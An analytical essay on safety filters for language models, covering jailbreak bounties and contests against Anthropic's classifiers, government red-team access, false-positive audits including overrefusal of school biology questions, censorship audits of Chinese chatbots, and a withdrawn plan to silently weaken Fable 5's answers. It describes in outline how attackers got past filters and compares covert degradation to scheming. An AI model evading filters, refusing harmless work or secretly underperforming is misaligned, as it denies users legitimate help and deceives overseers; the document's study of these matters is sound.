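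This test used the early prototype of the filter, which refused too much ordinary traffic for public use. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attacks against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model that relied only on its trained refusals and 0.5% of the time when both classifiers were on. They succeeded only 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filter.

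Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal. He thought that an approach which answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic chose the goal because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant got six of the ten answers in full detail, so Sharma and colleagues assume a 60% chance of a full answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of full answers to ten in a row is

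0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This is reassuring only if attackers can't keep trying at the steps that fail or find the missing information elsewhere.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

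An automatic grader told these participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have updated the classifiers and investigated people who kept triggering the filter. On the third day, it added prizes of up to $20,000, which may have attracted more effort. The questions also differed from those in the bounty programme, so we cannot tell which change let people through.

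### 1,700 hours on the successor

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty programmes on four versions of the filter. The last was the probe-based system for production use. Participants had API access and eight target questions, and could win up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the programme. For the two newest versions, they also received sample questions with the scoring criteria. The team called an approach a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

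| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Approaches that answered all eight questions | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | none in full detail | 33 hours on average for the five |
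| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | none | 30 hours |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate rests on a single case. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

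The newest version may therefore be only slightly harder to defeat than the oldest. The calculation treats attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses that outsiders find. Experts outside the programme discovered universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

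### Fable 5's filter against cyberattacks

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect, and promised to update it quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Anthropic's test tasks included exploiting software flaws, creating ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that older models could usually complete, so that failures would reflect refusals and blocks rather than a lack of ability.

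Anthropic ran two contests with Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. In the public contest, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind a filter very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had legitimate as well as harmful uses. In the private contest, on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants could write the system's instructions and use extra tools, including other models, as long as the tested model did the essential thinking. The system card does not mention Anthropic giving them any inside information about the filter.

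Anthropic's most important caveat is that participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers with API access can do both. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. The filter in the public contest used a probe trained on a different model.

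Even without these restrictions, 2,000 failures would not rule out a worrying success rate. If each submission had an independent 0.15% chance of success, all 2,000 would still fail about 5% of the time. With that 0.15% chance, about 150 of 100,000 automated attempts would succeed.

Anthropic's automated tester, a version of Opus 4.7 without the training to refuse harmful requests, had more freedom than the contestants. In each run, it had up to 400 turns with the target model and could go back or start again after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their usual filters. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The large drop is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are stronger, since the same tester attacked all three models. But a human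 expert may think of approaches that an automated tester doesn't.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the final launch version with manual and automated attacks, helped by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, it found an approach that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the approach sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through long tasks. The institute was still working on the approach when Anthropic released Fable 5. It warned that the results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the filter's relative strength, because its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

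Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The filter apparently resists known attacks much better than attacks that experts develop specifically for it. By Anthropic's own standard of holding out for several days, the filter did reasonably well on long tasks and poorly on single questions.

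### Later tests and contracted testers

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, effective across tasks and gives the attacker a large gain in capability. A narrower or less convenient jailbreak might not count as critical but could still do damage. In tests with an updated version of the internal automated tester, which received feedback about blocks and could backtrack after them, the two models were about equally resistant.

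Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the filters. In June, the companies mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5, and in September they tested Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, June | Five days to adapt an earlier approach, about five more on a published technique | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
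| 10a Labs, June | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE, June | Not stated | No completed tasks, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Trajectory Labs, September | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, September | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
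| Gray Swan's automated attacker, September | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to two questions |

In four of its September sessions, Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit, but a less capable model had to supply the critical parts. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1's contributions came from requests its policy allows. Even a filter that enforced the policy perfectly would have let those requests through, so keeping the threshold secret could not have prevented this.

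### What government testers receive

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Constitutional Classifiers with much more inside information than the bounty participants had. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company voluntarily gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards before release;
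- models with full, partial and no protection;
- details of the architecture and known vulnerabilities;
- the detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests;
- direct access to the classifiers' scores.

The institutes found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them and improved its detection of others. It restructured the safeguards after one universal jailbreak to address that whole class of attack. An automated system built by the testers had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was using to strengthen the filter when it published its account.

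OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar collaboration. OpenAI gave the British institute prototype safeguards and internal policy guidance to test its protections against biological misuse, then strengthened those protections in response. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, credits the institutes' work with concrete security improvements at both companies. It refers readers to the companies' own posts for details, so the public account of the fixes comes largely from the firms that made them. The AI Security Institute says it aims to help developers strengthen their systems and help governments understand the risks.

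In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute also compared how long its experts needed to defeat the safeguards on two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours, about a working day for one expert, on the later one. That is roughly 40 times as long, but the institute still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

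Each company decides whether to grant this kind of access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations received it. TNW had not verified the report independently, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. The Financial Times report concerns Mythos 5.1, the version with looser filters, so it does not establish whether the institute tested the filters on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's account of its robustness tests for Fable 5.1 does not mention the institute.

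### What the tests say about secrecy

These tests can't show how much secrecy contributes, because the attackers' knowledge changed together with their access, time and skill.

| Attackers | Known information about the filter | Tries and feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty participants | Architecture | One resubmission, with feedback on which answers passed | No universal jailbreak |
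| 2025 public participants | Published paper | More than 300,000 chats in all, automatic grading | One universal jailbreak |
| Participants in the bounty on the newest version | Sample questions and scoring criteria | API access, 198,000 attempts in all | One high-risk vulnerability |
| Participants in the Fable 5 contests | No inside information mentioned | No API access, no going back after a block | Two single-task successes |
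| UK and US institutes, on Constitutional Classifiers | Architecture, policy and live scores | Repeated testing over many months | Several universal jailbreaks |

The institutes knew the most about the filters and found the most weaknesses, which fits the argument for secrecy. Anthropic says that the documents let testers aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly" and that the scores helped them refine their attacks. This account is useful because Anthropic saw the work, but it gives no figure for the time saved. The institutes also had specialist staff, prototypes, unprotected models and, at critical stages, daily contact with Anthropic's engineers, so they might have found many of the same weaknesses without the scores.

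Some people with much less information also defeated the filters despite the secrecy. The winner of the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak with no reported access to the classifiers' scores or weights. Published research shows that attackers can partly learn how a hidden filter works from its visible decisions. The Fable 5 contests are a weak test of this danger because participants couldn't automate their attempts or go back after a block, which made it harder to learn from repeated decisions.

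An experiment on secrecy would have to vary only what attackers know. Researchers could randomly assign red-teamers of similar skill to two groups that attack the same filter with the same tasks, tools, pay and time. One group would receive only public information, while the other would also receive the filter's threshold and live scores. The researchers would record how many people succeeded, how many attempts they needed and how long they took. They could then repeat the experiment with different limits on attempts, since the theory predicts that a hidden rule protects less when attackers can keep trying.

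Measuring the effect of hiding blocks from users would need a separate comparison. Both groups would know equally little about the rule, but one would see a notice after every block and the other would get a weakened answer with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of hiding a block for the effect of hiding the threshold.

The experiment would need many people if success were rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

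n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

In the 2025 demonstration, four of the 339 participants, or 1.2%, got through all eight questions. If inside knowledge doubled that rate to 2.4%, researchers would need about 1,900 informed attackers and 1,900 uninformed ones to detect the difference. With easier tasks that 20% of uninformed attackers and 40% of informed ones could complete, about 80 people per group would be enough.

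A provider would hesitate to tell 80 strangers the threshold of a filter it still uses. It could instead test a retired filter, or train a new one to block something harmless, such as cake recipes. Results on a harmless subject would be easier to publish, but disguising a request for a cake recipe might be easier or harder than disguising a request for a weapon.

The value of secrecy would depend mostly on how much time inside knowledge saves attackers. Suppose a provider replaces its filter every week, and each replacement makes old attacks useless. If informed attackers need one day to defeat the filter and uninformed attackers need ten, secrecy protects it all week. If uninformed attackers need only two days, secrecy adds only one day of protection a week.

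## Measurements of filters in use: false alarms and what outsiders can detect

Contests with attackers show what gets past a filter, but not how often it interrupts people with harmless questions. Providers can count those interruptions in their own traffic, and Anthropic has published several such figures for Fable 5. Outsiders have to send questions and interpret the replies. In audits, they have found large differences between languages and between social groups, but they often can't tell whether a filter or the main model caused them.

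### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions, not messages, and includes correct blocks as well as false positives. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of exchanges were flagged.

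This is not a false positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated it as one. The practitioner also said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the filter significantly more often in testing. That could be true even if Anthropic's average is correct, because the average includes the many people who never mention security.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an early outside test by the pseudonymous seconds0, used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered them all.

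| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The 36% means little by itself, because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. seconds0 also stresses that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions each, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result for school biology alone is much stronger, because the filter blocked all 15 questions. If it blocked only 80% of such questions, that would happen less than 4% of the time.

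The main model was probably not the cause. Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 system card that Fable 5 without its production filters refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.49% with the standing instructions it receives in the Claude app. These prompts were different from the exam questions, but the gap in rates is very large.

For programmers, the filters became stricter before they became more permissive. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives while the company adapted the classifiers to new threats. Later that month, after Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more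 often, though Anthropic did not publish by how much.

In July, users were still complaining about blocked biology questions. NDTV Profit (2026) describes screenshots of questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The screenshots can show that blocks happened, but not how common they were.

### The August and September reductions

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that in its own tests, biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. It had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now get through far more often, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

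Anthropic says that it narrowed the safety margin and that the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Narrowing the margin alone would normally let more disguised harmful requests through, but a more accurate classifier could offset that. The 85% figure reflects both changes together.

It is also unclear what fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, but its September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applies it to flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there had been 100 fallbacks, 10 of them on dual-use requests that Anthropic still wants to block. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, 15 would remain and the harmless ones would have dropped from 90 to 5, a fall of 94%. If only the harmless ones fell by 85%, 23 or 24 fallbacks would remain in total.

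The September figure for cybersecurity is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gives it both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the fall comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the old rules restricted. That change reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate.

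The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the stricter version from the summer. If that version had raised interventions from 100 at launch to 150, for example, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is 40% below the launch level. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but it doesn't give a percentage.

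Anthropic had commercial reasons to make these changes. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

### The missing figure for missed requests

Anthropic has not published a matching figure for how many harmful requests the filters miss in real use. For biology, it says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. For cybersecurity, the nearest figure comes from a laboratory test. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a set of harmful examples, meaning they flag practically all of them. But a filter that misses 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of flagging every example in a set of 300.

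To check for false positives, Anthropic sampled users' cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of these each filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Real conversations are better evidence than invented questions, although the language model can misclassify them and Opus users may ask for different things than Fable users do.

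For vulnerability searches, Anthropic sampled only traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the sample can't reveal requests that the probes missed.

Measuring misses directly would be extremely laborious. On the invented service with 10 million exchanges, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The other five are scattered among nearly 10 million that it didn't flag, so reviewers would have to read about two million exchanges to find one. The lack of a miss rate measured in use is therefore understandable, but without one, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the drop in false positives came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

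### Moderation services and speech about particular groups

Outsiders can measure a filter's false alarms and misses by testing it on texts that people have already labelled. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services that screen text for hate speech. They used four public collections of texts and balanced each so that half the texts were hateful. One of the services, OpenAI's Moderation API, is also ChatGPT's hate-speech filter, according to the researchers.

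The table gives results for two of the collections. One contains long comments with openly hateful language. The other is partly machine-written and contains implicit hate speech, which demeans people without using slurs.

| Service | False positives, explicit | False negatives, explicit | False positives, implicit | False negatives, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
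| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a misprint, because the accuracy of 70.3% that Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test implies about 54%.

Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate speech, but when it was given one hateful and one harmless text from that collection, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It could therefore distinguish the two fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues could see this because the service returns scores.

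The services made more errors on texts about some groups than others. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. Most of the services often missed hateful texts about disabled people. Such gaps could arise if the texts collected about some groups happened to be harder to classify, so the researchers also wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the word for the group. In a third experiment, they estimated how much each word contributed to a score. They conclude that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hatred.

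The paired sentences work well for an outside audit. If two sentences differ by only one word and get different scores, that word caused the difference, and an auditor can establish this without seeing the classifier's weights. The error rates in the table apply less well to other settings, because half of the texts were hateful.

### Chinese chatbots: filter or model?

With a chatbot, an auditor also has to work out which part of the system refused. To do this, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, used the data that passes between a chatbot's server and the user's device. Conference Intel's (2026) summary of their talk of the same title lists the five services studied as DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu's chatbot, and describes filters on questions, web search results and answers.

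The services sometimes sent a nearly complete answer and then blocked it. This is unusually clear evidence of a filter, because the main model had generated most of the answer instead of refusing.

Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, has published some of the paper's figures. Every service except Baidu's blocked exactly the same questions in all five rounds of testing. But of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer, only 29 did so in every round. Baidu's chatbot hardly filtered questions, and 78.6% of its blocks came at the answer stage. Lantern reports that tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 found no difference in blocking between the three places.

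An output filter with a fixed rule can block the answer to a question on one attempt and allow it on the next, because the main model words its answer differently each time. An auditor who asks each question only once will therefore miss many of these blocks. If an answer has a 40% chance of being blocked, asking once misses the block 60% of the time, while asking five times misses it only about 8% of the time.

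*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for suppression inside the model. It tested DeepSeek's R1 through its API on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and counted the error "Content Exists Risk" as one type of censorship. When R1 did answer, the study compared the answer with the reasoning R1 had written beforehand to see what was left out. Such an omission suggests that the model itself suppressed the point, but the model may also have dropped it for ordinary reasons such as length.

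Researchers can determine more firmly whether R1's evasions come from training or from filters, because DeepSeek has published the model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's evasions carry over to models distilled from it (trained on its output). DeepSeek's server-side filters don't act on a copy that runs on someone else's computer, so at least some of the behaviour must come from training. Outsiders can't run this check on ChatGPT or Claude.

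*R1dacted* (2025) instead compares R1 with other companies' models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama, and uses "local" censorship to mean R1's refusal to discuss a topic that those models will discuss. This separates one company's policy from refusals common across the industry, such as those on harmful content, but it doesn't identify which layer produced the refusal.

A chatbot's refusals can depend as much on the language of a question as on its subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, refusals that an audit in English alone would have missed. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT models also refused questions about political figures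 more often in Chinese, but their count of refusals includes some replies where the model said it didn't know the person.

Some gaps in a chatbot's answers may come from its training data rather than from refusals. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on text that has survived state censorship may be less likely to express the views the censors removed, even if its developer added no filter and didn't train it to refuse.

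### The complaints about Gemini

In August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began to complain that its filters had become much stricter. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects forum posts about blocked fiction and a blocked question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It links the complaints to an app update from around 26 August, after which the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

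This is weak evidence of a change to the filters. People who write to a forum or leave an angry review aren't a fair sample of users, and a rating can fall for many reasons. Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models" in its release notes, so the main model may have changed as well, and a newly trained model could refuse more often even if the filters stayed the same.

The most detailed evidence is one user's series of 26 tests, which the article dates to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. The first date is before the update, and the second is after the article was published on 8 September. Even with a reliable date, the tests couldn't show that anything had changed, because there are no matching tests from before the update. The complaints justify a proper comparison, with the same prompts run on both versions of the app, but they don't establish that Google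 tightened its filters.

### Limits of an outside audit

Outsiders can count a filter's blocks without knowing its rules, but this can become very difficult if users aren't told when the filter acts. seconds0 could count Fable 5's blocks mechanically because each one produced the same error message. If the filter had weakened answers without notice, as Anthropic originally planned for some AI research requests, an auditor would have had to judge the quality of every answer and guess which ones the filter had changed.

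The count doesn't show why the filter acted. Fable 5 might have blocked the question about giraffes because its threshold was very low, because its training data contained too few school exercises, or because Anthropic had set it to block nearly everything about biology. All three would produce the same error message. Anthropic later explained that the third was the main reason. An auditor also can't work out the threshold from blocks alone, since a block shows only that the score was high enough.

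Measuring rare errors also takes many test questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 47,000 ordinary harmless questions before the change and another 47,000 after it. Small audits therefore concentrate on subjects near the filter's boundary, where blocks are common, so their rates don't represent what an average user experiences.

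All of this assumes that the filter stays the same during the audit. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. An audit that ran across those days would have combined results from two versions of the filter, without accurately describing either. seconds0 warns that the provider can retune the classifier without changing the model, so the filter may change even when the model name doesn't.

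Hartmann and colleagues dealt with the problem by repeating their first two experiments a few months later, with consistent results. Three of the five services they tested gave no date for the model in use, so repeating the experiments was the only way to check. Repetition can reveal that something has changed, but the auditor still has to work out whether it was the filter, the main model or the treatment of the test account. Providers could help by publishing a version number for each filter and changing it with every update. Auditors would then know when to repeat their tests, and attackers would learn only that the weights or the threshold might have changed.

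## Cases in which hidden rules or hidden decisions came to light

Under Anthropic's original plan, one of Fable 5's safeguards would have produced no notices for auditors to count. Anthropic itself disclosed the plan on page 13 of a 319-page system card and abandoned it within two days of the model's release. In other well-known cases, users noticed something odd or found the rules in files on their own machines.

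### The safeguard that users were not meant to see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these filters passed their request to an older model. A blog post published the next day, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), points out that a fourth safeguard, against using the model for frontier AI development, appeared only in the system card.

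The fourth safeguard also worked differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". The card named three possible methods: changing the text the main model receives (prompt modification), adding sets of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction (steering vectors), and adjusting the model by training only a small number of weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning).

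The press reports *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* (Futurism) wrongly describe this as a secret switch to a less capable model. The card expressly ruled out a switch. An auditor who suspected a switch could compare the answers with those of Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, but no public model would have matched a weakened Fable 5.

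Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That would be 3,000 exchanges out of 10 million. But if all of them came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the share of their requests affected would be

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%.

The share would be lower if the organisations were larger than average, as AI developers may well be. Even if the average across all customers is tiny, the effect on a few of them could be large.

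Anthropic wanted the restriction because it feared Claude would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though the company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms mainly restrain people who are willing to follow them. In a statement quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company also said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their computer chips.

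### What the critics objected to

The protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they came from both Anthropic's regular critics and safety experts who usually side with the company. Some people objected to the restriction, some to the secrecy, and many to both.

Critics of the secrecy said users could no longer assume the model was doing its best. Understanding AI quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, as calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares the plan to scheming, in which a model appears to help while secretly pursuing another goal. Safety researchers usually worry that a model will do this on its own, but here the developer would have caused something similar on purpose. The post calls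 the precedent dangerous, though it doesn't accuse Anthropic of being hostile to humanity.

Researchers also had a practical problem, because much AI safety work, such as experiments with training methods and studies of how models work internally, resembles frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends in the field whether the safeguard would affect their research, almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

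Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, told WIRED that hidden weakening could also hinder companies that test models for safety and reliability. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, illustrate the problem. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88%. Because a fallback leaves a record, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. If the filters had silently weakened the answers instead, an outside tester would have seen a lower score and probably concluded that the model was worse at the task.

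Brown also said that developers wouldn't find out whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules. A visible block at least warns an honest customer who has misread the terms, while a hidden one lets that customer carry on with worse results.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would delay research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Telling users about each intervention does not resolve either objection. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the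 whole category of refusals.

### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that requests flagged for frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and hacking. It admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The next day it revised the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections.

The revised card still reports that early prototypes of the old safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in copies of Mythos 5 that were already in use, and that the model's output showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase these signs. The prototypes suggest that selectively weakening a model without side effects is difficult, and users may well notice when a model repeatedly fails to reason.

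Outsiders had very little time to study the hidden version or compare it with the visible one. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

It is also hard to tell whom the hidden safeguard affected. Futurism quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis complaining that Fable 5's filters were already catching the firm's work on running AI models on graphics chips. The claim is unverified, and the safeguard's design made it almost impossible to check. Any notice SemiAnalysis saw must have come from a different filter, because this safeguard showed none, and if the firm saw only poor answers, the model may just have made mistakes.

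### Testing Anthropic's argument

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison reproduces. The reasoning has four steps:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time.
3. An invisible safeguard is harder to probe, so it can target a narrower set of requests.
4. A narrower safeguard produces fewer false positives and can launch sooner.

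The first step is sound, since each visible decision can reveal up to one bit about the rule. Without a notice, an attacker has to infer whether the safeguard intervened from the quality of the answers. The added difficulty depends on how much the safeguard weakens the answers.

Suppose an engineer can test whether each answer works, and 80% of Fable 5's normal answers do. If only 60% of the weakened answers work, the engineer needs about 78 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the sample-size formula given earlier for an experiment on red-teamers. If only 20% of the weakened answers work, about seven of each kind are enough. With a visible notice, the engineer needs only one answer. Hiding the decision therefore slows probing, but the protection is limited because drastic weakening is easy to detect and slight weakening still gives a rival most of the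 help.

The comparison also requires answers known to be normal. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader predicted that a state would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers, and that the safeguard would therefore fool only ordinary people. Another doubted this, because somebody who has never seen the model's best work on a subject may not recognise worse work. How hard it is to recognise a weakened answer depends on the task. An engineer can time a piece of code, but may need weeks to find out that a research idea was mediocre. The first reader is probably right about who could run enough tests, since a rival laboratory can automate hundreds of them and a student can't.

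By taking the second step, Anthropic in effect admitted that the hidden safeguard was less robust than a visible one would have to be. It evidently wasn't confident that the safeguard would work if its design were public, and used secrecy to save time. Secrecy can be a reasonable stopgap, but Anthropic had also announced the safeguard on page 13 of its system card, so any rival who read that page knew to look for it.

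*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises the question of why Anthropic didn't also hide its interventions for hacking and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous, if hiding them gives better protection. One possible reason is that a weakened answer may still contain something useful to an attacker, while a fallback limits the help to what the older model can give. Another is that false positives would be more harmful, since a hospital's security team, for example, could unknowingly act on deliberately poor advice. Anthropic's statement mentions neither reason, only its wish to release the model quickly and safely.

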